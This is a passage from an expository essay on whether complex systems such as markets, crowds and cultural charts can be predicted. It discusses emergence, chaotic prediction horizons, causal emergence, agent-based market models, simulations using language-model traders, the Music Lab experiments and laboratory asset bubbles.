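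Real predictions always have errors and a limited range, yet we still call an eclipse predictable. Tabatabaei Ghomi therefore presents Bedau with a dilemma. If weak emergence means that nobody can derive a state with complete accuracy except by simulation, every physical system is weakly emergent, since nobody can predict any of them with complete accuracy. If approximate derivations count, irreducibility no longer guarantees that simulation is the only way to derive the state.

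The second half of the dilemma is convincing, but the first overlooks the difference between physical systems and exact models. Nobody can predict a real pendulum exactly, because measurements and models have errors, whether or not a shortcut exists. Automata have no measurement error. Rule 90 has an exact shortcut, and if someone proved that Rule 30 had none, the two would differ even when predictions must be exact. Bedau's definition can therefore sort automata and other exact models, but it is much less useful for markets and immune systems, where people accept approximate answers.

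Another approach is to treat emergence as a matter of degree. The philosopher Paul Hovda proposed in 2008 that a fact is more emergent the more simulation someone needs to derive it. By that measure, the fate of the R pentomino in the Game of Life is more emergent than the path of a glider. But the amount of simulation needed depends on which other methods of reasoning are allowed. Someone who isn't allowed to infer that a repeating cycle will continue has to simulate every step of the glider's path. Hovda acknowledged the problem, and Tabatabaei Ghomi takes it to show that the measure partly reflects arbitrary choices about how to describe a system and count the steps. Comparing how the work grows as the task gets larger would remove some of the arbitrariness, but it would again give little information about short forecasts.

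### How far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, the obstacle is the growth of measurement errors, whether or not a shortcut exists. While an error is small, it grows on average by a factor of e^(λt) in time t, where e is about 2.718. If the error starts at δ and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for a time T such that δe^(λT) = Δ. Solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

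T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow. The errors δ and Δ must be in the same units.

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days. Then λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. If today's measurement is wrong by 0.1 degrees and an error of 3.2 degrees makes the forecast useless, Δ/δ is 32. The error reaches that size after five doublings, so the horizon is ten days. Thermometers ten times as accurate would extend the horizon by less than seven days. A thirty-day forecast would need a starting measurement about a thousand times as accurate as the original.

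The formula assumes that the forecaster's model is perfect and that λ stays the same, which are strong assumptions for a market whose traders keep changing their rules. The horizon also depends on the quantity being forecast. In an example from *Prediction*, the individual paths of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office become unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature in ten minutes' time is easy to predict.

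### Can a summary carry more information than the details?

In all these examples, a coarser description is easier to use but contains less information. In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued that a coarser description can sometimes be more informative about causes than the complete one. He called this causal emergence and measured it with a quantity called effective information.

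Effective information is the number of bits that a system's current state reveals about its next state when an experimenter sets the current state at random, with every state equally likely. It equals the uncertainty about the next state without knowing the current state, minus the average uncertainty that remains after learning it.

A simple example is a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves to one of those three at random, and from state 4 it always stays in state 4. If the experimenter picks each state a quarter of the time, each state is also equally likely to come next, so the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, before the choice is known. Three times out of four, the choice is state 1, 2 or 3, which leaves three equally likely next states and an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Choosing state 4 leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining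 uncertainty is about 1.19 bits, so effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

States 1 to 3 can be grouped into a single state, A, with state 4 renamed B. A always leads to A and B always leads to B. If the experimenter picks A and B equally often, the choice determines which of two equally likely states comes next, so effective information is exactly 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than before grouping. The gain is larger if the random group is larger. With seven states moving at random among themselves and one staying put, effective information is about 0.54 bits before grouping and still 1 bit after.

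In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in 2017 that the gain was a "normalization issue". In the first calculation, the experimenter chooses states 1 to 4 equally often, and so chooses A three times as often as B. In the second, the experimenter chooses A and B equally often. If the experimenter still chose A three-quarters of the time, the grouped description would also score 0.81 bits and the gain would disappear. Aaronson added that someone who knows the exact state can always work out the group, so the grouped description can't give better predictions.

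The arithmetic is right. In *A primer on causal emergence* (2021), Hoel replied that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. A later example about a light switch makes his argument for treating A and B equally clearer. To find out what a switch does, an experimenter tries "on" and "off" without weighting them by how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each. That is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it means the extra information comes from changing the experiment, not from the same system becoming more predictable.

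Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that Hoel's method can also group states with different effects. They compare this with measuring total cholesterol. If one kind is harmful and another protective, the effect of raising the total depends on the mixture. Hoel's definition gets a single answer by giving every state in a group equal weight, and Eberhardt and Lee see no good reason to expect equal weights in nature.

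Newer work has changed the theory but has not settled the dispute. *Consilience in Causation* (2025) reported causal emergence under more than a dozen measures of causation, of which effective information was the most conservative. Agreement among these measures provides less support than their number suggests, because nearly all of them are built from the same two quantities, how reliably a cause produces its effect and how far the effect depends on that cause.

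In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) accepted that a theory of causal emergence should not depend on choosing all states equally often, and replaced the measure. He wrote in a post, *Now published*, that "holes and flaws existed" in the original mathematics. The new score is, in effect, the old one divided by the maximum possible for a system with that number of states. With equal weights, the four-state system scores 0.81 out of 2, or 0.41, and the grouped version scores 1 out of 1. If A keeps its three-quarters share, as Aaronson wanted, the grouped version scores 0.81 out of 1. Both descriptions then carry the same 0.81 bits, and the grouped one still scores higher only because its maximum is lower. It is tidier, which may be a good reason to use it in an explanation, but it does not better predict what will happen.

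Two other publications point out difficulties in applying these measures. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that choosing the grouping with the most effective information ignores any error that the grouping introduces, the error that Israeli and Goldenfeld's test excludes. Hoel's new method, however, discards groupings that misrepresent the system's behaviour. *Information theoretic measures for emergence and causality* (2026) describes an application to protein networks in more than 1,800 species, where the grouped descriptions were less noisy and the effect was generally stronger in multicellular organisms. But it lists two open problems, large systems and systems whose next state depends on more than the present one. Both apply to markets, which are large and whose traders remember past prices.

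Hoel distinguishes causation from prediction, and grants that someone who knew everything about the particles in a room could presumably predict what its thermostat will read. So even if he is right about causal emergence, it is not evidence that a whole cannot be predicted from its parts.

### Why the theorems do not settle particular cases

Theorems about undecidability and irreducibility do not prove that nobody can predict an economy, though people sometimes cite them as proof. Cook's result implies that no single method answers a certain yes-or-no question about Rule 110 for every possible starting row. For any one row, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. Finding out which program is right can be hard, but for many rows it is easy. For example, a row with no black cells stays white for ever.

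Problems that people solve every day show the same gap between the worst case and the case at hand. The travelling-salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of towns. No known method is fast for every list, though approximate answers are easier to find than exact ones. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a computer using every atom in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries for a hundred towns, but the estimate applies only to a computer that tries every route. In 2006, mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest.

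A market has one history and a finite number of traders, and a forecaster usually wants to predict next week, not the infinite future. It might be possible to arrange traders so that their orders carried out any computation, as Cook did with cells. That would prove that some contrived markets are undecidable if they can grow without limit, but would leave open whether the New York Stock Exchange resembles them. A market also responds to outside news, which a theorem about an automaton running on its own does not cover.

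None of this shows that markets or immune systems are predictable. Their parts may be too numerous to simulate, errors may grow too fast, and there may be no useful coarse description. Some things about a system can also be predictable when others are not. Anyone who can see the whole order book can calculate the price at which an order for 250 shares will finish, if nobody else acts first, but the book is little help in predicting next year's price. An immunologist can estimate how many descendants a lymphocyte will have after ten divisions without being able to predict which of a person's lymphocytes will respond to a new virus. To find out whether a forecast is possible, researchers have to choose a quantity, a period and an acceptable error, and then attempt the forecast.

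## Simulations of markets and crowds

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which each agent follows its own rules and the overall result comes from what the agents do. A researcher writes rules for a hundred traders or rioters, chooses their starting positions, and runs the program, usually many times with different random numbers. Economists often have to assume that all traders are alike to solve equations for a price, but simulated agents can differ and can change their rules as they learn. However, a surprising result may come from a programming error or an arbitrary design choice.

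Researchers test a model on a case with a known answer and change its settings to see whether the result holds. They also compare its output with real data, preferably data they did not use to build it. The agents' rules need checking too, because a model can produce realistic prices even if its simulated traders behave unlike real ones.

### Riots and thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gave each member of a crowd a threshold for joining a riot, like the bees' thresholds in Miller and Page's hive under attack.

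In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the others join one by one until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The average threshold has risen by only 0.01. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

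The size of the riot follows from a short calculation. Let F(x) be the proportion of the crowd whose thresholds are x or less, with thresholds now expressed as proportions. If a proportion r(t) of the crowd is rioting at one step, the proportion at the next step is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the spread of thresholds increases, the final number of rioters creeps up to about six. Then, when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, it leaps to nearly 100. With a standard deviation of 12, for example, the riot stops at about four people. With a standard deviation of 13, it grows slowly through 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 23 people, and then reaches 45, 94 and 100 in three more steps.

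Anyone with a full list of thresholds could predict these riots by hand. The obstacle is missing information about the individuals, and near the critical point that information has to be unusually detailed, because the average threshold and a good estimate of the spread are not enough. Granovetter also imagined a city in which exactly 1 per cent of people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather at random. In a crowd that matched the city exactly, everyone would riot. But about 37 per cent of the crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1, so about half the crowds produce at most one rioter.

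The odds of a riot may be predictable even when a single crowd's behaviour is not. If one gathering in ten turns into a large riot, a town with one gathering has a 90 per cent chance of staying calm, but a city with ten has only a 35 per cent chance, even if its people are no angrier. Granovetter suggested that this might explain why, in a study of American racial disorders between 1961 and 1968, the size of a city's black population was by far the best predictor of how many disorders it had.

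Real crowds also contain friends, who influence one another more than strangers do. When Granovetter's colleagues added friendships to the simulation, the crowd with the missing threshold rarely produced more than five to ten rioters. The crowd with every threshold from 0 to 99 was much more fragile, and for most settings the most common outcome was a single rioter. By contrast, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to who is in the crowd, and therefore more predictable. If one person joins slightly too early, the riot can continue past a gap in the thresholds that would otherwise have stopped it.

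### The El Farol problem

Unlike Granovetter's rioters, the people in Arthur's bar problem learn, and their learning changes what there is to predict. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) named the problem after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with Irish music on Thursdays. Each of 100 people wants to go only if fewer than 60 will be there. They cannot consult one another and know only the attendance in past weeks. If they all forecast a crowd, nobody goes, and if they all forecast a quiet night, everybody goes, so either shared forecast turns out to be wrong.

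Arthur wrote several dozen forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" and "the same as five weeks ago", and gave each person a random handful. Every week, each person followed whichever of their rules had the best record so far. If 35 people came last week, someone using the first rule would expect 35 and go. Someone whose rule subtracts last week's figure from 100 would expect 65 and stay at home.

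Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always settled at 60. About 40 per cent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and about 60 per cent forecast fewer, although the rules in use kept changing. Arthur compared this to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go. If, for a long time, 70 per cent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people, only about 30 would come, and more people would adopt rules that forecast about 30. Regular cycles also disappeared, because people who noticed that the bar was full every third week stayed away in those weeks.

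Average attendance is therefore easy to predict without knowing anyone's rules, provided the rules are varied enough. Predicting next Thursday's attendance requires knowing all the rules and each rule's record. But anyone with a copy of the simulation could get that figure by running it one week ahead, because it involved no further chance once Arthur had dealt out the rules and set the starting conditions.

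It is less clear that real people reason as Arthur's agents do. If everyone ignored past attendance and went to the bar with probability 0.6, the average attendance would also be 60. Because several kinds of behaviour can produce this average, it is poor evidence for any one of them. Models of markets have the same problem.

### The Santa Fe artificial stock market

In *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996) applied the same idea to trading. Their market had 25 traders, who divided their money between a share with a fluctuating dividend and a safe bond with fixed interest. Each trader had 100 forecasting rules. A rule might forecast that the price plus dividend will fall by 4 per cent when the price has risen for three periods and is not too high compared with the dividend. In every period, each trader combined the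 most accurate of the rules that applied and worked out how many shares to hold. The program then found the price at which the traders' total demand equalled the number of shares.

Holland's genetic algorithm occasionally replaced each trader's poor rules with mutated or recombined versions of better ones. The main experiments compared slow learning, in which the algorithm ran about once every 1,000 periods, with faster learning, in which it ran about once every 250. Arthur and colleagues ran the market 25 times at each speed, for 250,000 periods each time.

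When learning was slow, the price settled close to what standard theory predicts for identical, fully rational traders. Few shares changed hands, and no bubbles or crashes appeared. When learning was faster, small bubbles and crashes came and went, and trading volume was about three times as high. Traders also seemed to take up technical trading, using past prices to forecast future ones. Arthur and colleagues explained that beliefs can reinforce one another. If several traders expect a rising price to keep rising, their buying pushes it up, and their forecasting rule proves accurate.

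They had checked the program beforehand in two ways. When they gave all the traders the forecasts that standard theory recommends, the market produced the price the theory predicts. When they showed the traders a series of prices from the theory, the traders learned roughly the right forecasts. In another trial, they removed some successful traders, froze their rules, and returned them to the market much later. These traders then did worse than average, which suggests that the market had changed.

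These checks missed a bias in the procedure for mutating rules, which tended to add market conditions to them. The economist Norman Ehrentreich identified it in 2002 in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*. Because of this bias, running the genetic algorithm more often made technical trading look more common than it was. With the bias removed, traders learned to ignore the signals at both speeds, although prices still behaved differently under slow and fast learning. The finding that there are two regimes therefore holds up better than the original account of what traders were doing in them.

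### What real prices have in common

Economists judge these models mainly by whether they reproduce statistical regularities found in the prices of shares, currencies and many other assets. *Stochastic Behavioral Asset pricing Models*, a survey by Lux, puts three of them first: returns (percentage changes in price over a day or some other period) are hard to predict, they have fat tails, and their volatility comes in clusters.

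Fat tails mean that very large returns are much more common than a bell curve implies. Under a bell curve, a return of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three. In many real markets, the probability of a return larger than x falls roughly in proportion to x⁻³, so a return twice as large is only about eight times rarer. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 per cent in a day, which would practically never happen under a bell curve fitted to ordinary days.

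Clustered volatility means that large price changes tend to follow large ones, and small changes tend to follow small ones. Within a single series of prices, the size of the next change is therefore partly predictable, but its direction is hardly predictable at all. If a share moved by 5 per cent today, a forecaster can reasonably expect a bigger than usual move tomorrow but has little idea whether it will be up or down.

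The Santa Fe market reproduced some of this. With faster learning, its volatility and trading volume clustered, as they do for IBM shares. But extreme returns were still rarer than for real shares. Excess kurtosis, which measures how common extreme returns are and is zero for a bell curve, rose from 0.01 with slow learning to 0.34 with faster learning. For daily returns on real shares, it is usually well above 1.

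### Traders who switch strategies

Lux and Marchesi (1998), in *Scaling and Criticality in a Stochastic Multi-Agent Model of a Financial Market*, obtained much fatter tails by simulating traders who switch between strategies. Fundamentalists buy when the price is below what they think the share is worth and sell when it is above. Chartists follow the crowd and the recent trend, buying when they are optimistic and selling when they are pessimistic. If buyers outnumber sellers, the price tends to rise.

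*Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, a review of this research, sets out the rules for switching. The rate at which a pessimistic chartist becomes optimistic is proportional to e^U, and the rate of the opposite change is proportional to e^(−U), where

U = a × (majority opinion) + b × (price trend)

Majority opinion runs from −1, when all chartists are pessimists, to 1, when all are optimists. The constants a and b determine how strongly chartists respond to each other and to the price. When U is 0, a pessimist is as likely to become an optimist as an optimist is to become a pessimist. When U is 1, the change to optimism is about seven times as likely as the reverse. Traders also move between the chartist and fundamentalist camps according to which strategy seems more profitable.

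When the price is close to the share's underlying value and has no trend, neither strategy has an advantage. The proportion of chartists then drifts at random, and as long as it stays low, the market is calm. If the proportion passes a critical level, chartists begin to amplify each other's buying and selling, and the price swings violently. Large gaps between price and value make fundamentalism profitable again, so traders switch back and the market calms down. According to *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, these episodes produce both the clusters of volatility and the fat tails.

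In the simulated prices, the probability of a return larger than x fell roughly in proportion to x^(−2.6), close to the figure for real prices. Volatility had a long memory, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 means none. Neither regularity could have come from the news about the share's underlying value, because Lux and Marchesi had made that news random and free of clusters. The strongest part of their result is therefore that traders' interactions are enough to generate both.

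The result depends on the number of traders, though. As the number grows, the swings weaken and eventually vanish, leaving returns that follow a bell curve. This is probably because random switches cancel out in a large population, so the proportion of chartists seldom drifts far enough to cause large swings. According to the review, the same problem occurs in other artificial markets and probably affects most of them. Real markets have very many traders, yet their returns still have fat tails. To explain those tails by traders' switching, a model would need something that keeps their decisions from averaging out, such as a few very large firms or widespread imitation.

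### Borrowing and forced sales

Debt can produce the same regularities without any changes of mood. In *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009) modelled investment funds that borrow to buy underpriced shares. Suppose a fund has $10 of its own and borrows $40 to buy $50 worth of shares. Its leverage, the value of its shares divided by its own money, is 5, the most its lender allows. If the price falls by 10 per cent, the shares are worth $45 and the fund has only $5 of its own, so its leverage rises to 9. The lender makes a margin call, a demand that the fund bring its borrowing back within the limit, and the fund has to sell $20 worth of shares, nearly half its holding. The sale lowers the price further, which pushes other funds over their limits.

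Below their leverage limit, the same funds steady the market because they buy when the price falls. A fund at its limit has to sell into a falling market, even if its managers are sure that the shares are cheap. *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011) describes a model in which returns followed a bell curve when the funds could not borrow, but had fat tails when they could. The fat tails were mostly on the side of losses, since these funds could only bet on rising prices.

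A regulator could use this explanation to look for heavy borrowing before a crash. It does not imply that anyone can predict the day of the crash, which depends on when a chance fall in the price pushes enough funds over their limits.

### Traders who choose at random

Traders in all these markets have some kind of strategy. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced strategy with random numbers. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that students on a course about computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University had written trading programs and wanted to compete against one by their teacher. Gode and Sunder wrote one whose strategy was a single line of code. Sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers offered a random price between zero and the most the good was worth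 to them. The only restriction was that nobody could propose a trade at a loss.

Gode and Sunder filled a market with twelve identical random traders, six buyers and six sellers. Standard theory predicted a price of $82 to $86. The random traders' prices varied more than those of human students but came close to that range. The traders also obtained about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, about the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, and found many, but none that changed the result.

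If a good costs the seller $40 and is worth $100 to the buyer, trading it creates a gain of $60 whether the price is $45 or $95, because the price only determines how they divide the gain. The total gain falls when the wrong people trade, for example when a seller with a cost of $90 replaces one with a cost of $40. But the seller with the higher cost cannot ask for less than $90, so the cheaper seller is more likely to make the sale. Sunder describes a simple mathematical model in which even an unlimited number of badly placed rivals cannot reduce the gains below about 80 per cent of the maximum.

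The ban on losses matters too. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that random traders without the ban obtained about 90 per cent of the possible gains, and their prices did not converge. Gode and Sunder called the ban a budget constraint and treated it as a market rule. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no exchange could enforce it. A buyer may bring $700 to buy something worth only $500 to her, and the exchange cannot know what it is worth to her. Refusing to pay more than $500 is her own decision, and a rational one. This objection is right, so the random traders had a little more intelligence than their name suggests. They still had no memory, made no forecasts and did not try to get the best price.

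Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the prices converged. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with traders who learned from past offers which prices others would accept. With random traders, the range of possible prices narrows during a period as the buyers willing to pay the most and the sellers willing to accept the least finish trading, but it widens again when the next period begins.

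In 1997 the computer scientist Dave Cliff argued that random traders' average price is close to the theoretical price only for certain patterns of supply and demand, and *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) repeats his objection. *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites later analyses that favour Gode and Sunder, including one that found a mistake in the theory behind Cliff's objection. Either way, an efficient allocation requires very little learning, but steady prices seem to require some.

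Replacing business students with random numbers hardly changed the total gains, whereas changing one person's threshold by one in Granovetter's riot cut the number of rioters from a hundred to one. How much an observer needs to know about the parts therefore depends on the system and on the quantity being measured. Random traders also make a useful baseline. If they reproduce some feature of a market, explaining that feature doesn't require a theory of trading strategy. Ladley describes simulations in which random traders' prices became less volatile simply because the exchange's order book could store more orders. In another case, random traders reproduced five of seven effects of price limits that economists had attributed to people changing their strategies.

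### Choosing between mechanisms

The main weakness of these models is that different mechanisms fit the same regularities. Learning, changes of mood and forced sales all produce clustered volatility and make large returns more common. Bubbles also have several possible causes. In laboratory markets, people often bid the price of an asset far above its value before it crashes. In 2006 the economists John Duffy and Utku Ünver reproduced this pattern with nearly random simulated traders, which based their offers partly on the last price and became less likely to buy as time passed.

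These models have many adjustable parameters and are tested against few facts. The full Lux–Marchesi model has about a dozen parameters besides the number of traders, and the modellers judged it mainly on the tails of the return distribution and the persistence of volatility. Yet the choice of mechanism matters for policy, because a limit on borrowing should calm a market if margin calls cause its crashes but may do little if imitation causes them.

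One response is calibration, which means choosing a model's settings so that its output matches real data as closely as possible. In *Structural stochastic volatility in asset pricing dynamics* (2012), the economists Reiner Franke and Frank Westerhoff calibrated several models of strategy switching to daily returns on a stock index and compared the results. The best model included a moderate amount of herding and matched the main regularities well. Comparing several models is fairer than presenting a single one that happens to fit. But the comparison covered only related models, so it did not show that herding explains real prices better than debt does.

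Forecasting is a harder test, because modellers cannot adjust the settings to fit data that do not exist yet. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), the economists Sebastian Poledna, Michael Gregor Miess, Cars Hommes and Katrin Rabitsch built a detailed simulation of the Austrian economy from national accounts, census figures and other official data. When they tested it on held-back data, its forecasts of quantities such as output were competitive with those of standard economic models. This is good evidence that agent-based models can do more than reproduce known patterns. But output changes slowly compared with share prices, and the simulation matched the standard models rather than beating them.

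Independent evidence about the agents, such as traders' accounts, would also help, because two models that produce identical prices may imply different behaviour by traders. The leverage model implies that funds are close to their borrowing limits before a crash, and the Lux–Marchesi model implies that more traders follow trends before a volatile period.

### Language models as traders

Large language models offer another way to specify the agents. A researcher describes a role and the state of the market in words and asks the model what to buy or sell, instead of writing a formula for each trader. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), the finance researcher Alejandro Lopez-Lira put such traders in a simulated stock market with an order book. He instructed them to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers, and the market showed bubbles and slow reactions to information,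 as real ones do. But since the traders followed their instructions, the realistic prices may depend a good deal on which roles he chose.

Laboratory experiments with people provide a better test, because researchers can put language models in the same situation. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Henning and colleagues used a well-known design in which human traders usually produce a bubble. The language models priced the asset close to its true value and produced only weak bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's.

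Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes had more success in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), which used markets where traders only forecast the price. In some of these markets, high forecasts push the price up, as when investors buy a share that they expect to rise. In others, they push it down, as when farmers who expect a high price plant more and create a glut. Human groups usually find the stable price quickly in the second kind of market but often overshoot it in the first. Language models reproduced this difference when the researchers let them see the last three periods and made their answers more variable. Even then, the models differed from one another less than people do.

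Language models can imitate some broad patterns of human trading, but using them has not yet solved the problem of choosing between mechanisms. Their training data probably includes descriptions of famous market experiments, so matching the published results is less impressive. Their similarity to one another is a more serious problem. When each person in a crowd has a threshold for how many others must riot before they join in, one missing threshold can determine whether one person riots or a hundred do. A simulation whose members are too alike will get the gaps between thresholds wrong even if it gets the average person right.

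## Experiments and records from online crowds and real markets

Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, imagine telling a devoted fan that it could just as easily have flopped. The fan can reply that the book had what readers wanted and the publishers failed to see it. Sales figures can't settle the argument, because the book came out only once. To find out how much luck mattered, someone would have to release the book in several copies of the same world and compare the sales.

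### A music market with eight histories

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe two experiments in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by bands that almost nobody had heard of. The 14,341 participants, most of them young Americans, listened to as many songs as they liked, rated each one, and could then download it.

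The site assigned people at random. A fifth joined an independent group and saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and nobody knew that other worlds existed. In each experiment, a world had about 700 people and the independent group about 1,400.

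A song's success was its share of all downloads in its world. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share and approaches 1 if a single song takes everything. They measured a song's unpredictability by the average gap between its shares in two worlds:

u = (sum of the gaps for all pairs of worlds) / (number of pairs)

For example, if a song won 1, 2 and 6 per cent of downloads in three worlds, the gaps would be 1, 4 and 5 points, and its unpredictability would be their average, 3.3 points. With eight worlds, the average covers 28 pairs. Some gaps would appear even if everyone ignored the counts, since no two groups of 700 people have exactly the same tastes. The researchers therefore split the independent group into random halves a thousand times and used the typical gap between halves as a baseline.

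In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, randomly ordered for each person. The Gini coefficient was 0.24 in the independent group and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. Success was also less predictable in the worlds than in the independent group. Songs that were popular in the independent group rarely did badly in the worlds and unpopular ones rarely did well, but a song in between could finish almost anywhere.

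In the second experiment, each world listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. People now had almost a 50 per cent chance of listening to whichever song was in first place, compared with about 20 per cent in the first experiment. The Gini coefficient rose to between 0.45 and 0.56, higher than in any world of the first experiment. Unpredictability rose by about half, although Salganik and Watts note that it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The two experiments also recruited from different parts of the same teenage website, and the proportion of women rose from 36 to 74 per cent. The comparison between experiments is therefore weaker than the comparison between the worlds and the independent group, which depended only on random assignment.

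Salganik and Watts also worked out how much a record company could have gained from market research. Guessing that every song would get an equal share would have given a total error of 0.77 in the second experiment, on a scale where 2 is the worst. Knowing exactly how popular each song was in the independent group cut the error by only 16 per cent, to 0.65. In a third experiment, with 2,930 people who were older and more international, the same kind of information cut the error by 38 per cent. They listened to about twice as many songs each, which probably gave good songs a better chance of being noticed. But the outcome in one of the third experiment's worlds was almost useless for predicting the outcome in one of the second's.

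Salganik and colleagues concluded that some of the unpredictability is inherent, and that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove it. The conclusion about songs follows from the design, because all eight worlds had the same songs, but the conclusion about participants does not. The worlds contained different people, who arrived in a different order, and the groups were alike only on average, like the randomly gathered crowds in Granovetter's imaginary city. Someone who knew each visitor's tastes, how far each would follow the crowd and when each would arrive might have predicted all eight charts.

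Music Lab is therefore good evidence that outcomes can be unpredictable because facts about the parts are unknown, including facts that no company could realistically collect, but not that any outcome was impossible to derive in principle. The experiment also cannot measure how much luck matters in the real music business. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger there because real listeners choose among far more songs, talk to their friends, and hear from critics and advertisers.

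### False counts and better rankings

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*. They found that the download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Social influence therefore brought some songs to more people's attention, but people still judged the songs they heard by their own taste.

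*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes a later experiment with 12,207 people, in which Salganik and Watts showed some visitors false counts that inverted the popularity ranking. Most songs that falsely appeared popular did become more popular, so a forecast of success can help to bring it about. But the false ranking did not simply become the true one, because the best songs recovered in the long run.

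The website designer's choices also affect how unpredictable the market is. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, asked 1,621 people to choose one of ten science stories, read it, and recommend it if they found it interesting. Some worlds ranked the stories by number of recommendations. Others ranked them by quality, estimated as recommendations divided by readings. On that measure, a story that 20 people read and 10 recommend ranks above one that 100 people read and 40 recommend.

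When people could see how popular each story was, outcomes differed much less between worlds that ranked by quality than between worlds that ranked by popularity. Abeliuk and colleagues concluded that markets are made unpredictable by how they use social influence, not by social influence itself. However, part of the difference comes from the experiment's design. They estimated quality by pooling the readings and recommendations from all the worlds, so every world that ranked by quality had the same list at any moment, and would tend to have similar outcomes even if the list was wrong. In a real market, quality can be estimated only from that market's own history. Each world also had only about 100 people. And in Music Lab's first experiment, the download counts made success less predictable even though the songs' positions were random. Ranking by quality is still sensible, since it stops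 a story from staying at the top merely because it was there first.

### Bubbles in the laboratory

Nobody can say for certain what a song is worth, and the same is true of most shares. An experimenter can create a share whose value everyone knows. Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, gave people cash and shares that paid a random dividend at the end of each of 15 trading periods. In the version that Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, describe, the dividend averaged 24 cents and the share was worth nothing after the last payment. Its value before period t was therefore

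$0.24 × (15 − t + 1)

which is $3.60 before the first period, $1.92 before the eighth and $0.24 before the last. The experimenters worked this out and told every trader before each period.

Prices should have fallen steadily from $3.60, but 14 of the 22 markets had a bubble followed by a crash. According to Porter and Smith, inexperienced traders typically pushed the price to two or three times the share's value, and the boom lasted ten or eleven periods. Nearly all these markets had crashed back to the true value by the end.

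A trader who knows that a share is worth $2 may still pay $4 for it if she expects to sell it for $5. What she lacks is knowledge of what the others will do. The researchers asked traders to forecast the next period's average price and rewarded the best forecaster. Traders expected prices to rise from early on, and their average forecast missed every sudden jump and every turning point, catching up one period later. A simple equation did better:

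change in price = a + b × (bids − offers in the previous period)

Here a should be about minus 24 cents, the amount by which the share's value falls each period, and b measures how strongly prices respond when more people are trying to buy than to sell. The equation often predicted turning points, because bids became scarcer before the price fell. But it accounted for only between 4 and 63 per cent of the variation in price changes, depending on the market.

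Porter and Smith reviewed 72 of these markets, including attempts to prevent bubbles. Neither giving everyone the same starting portfolio nor replacing the random dividend with a fixed one had a clear effect. Corporate executives and professional dealers produced bubbles much like those of students. In one trial, three graduate students read the 1988 paper beforehand, received extra data on bids and offers, and were allowed to sell shares they did not own. When the other traders were new to the game, heavy buying overwhelmed the informed students, who reached their selling limit by period 11. When the others had played once before, the informed students brought the price close to the shares' value.

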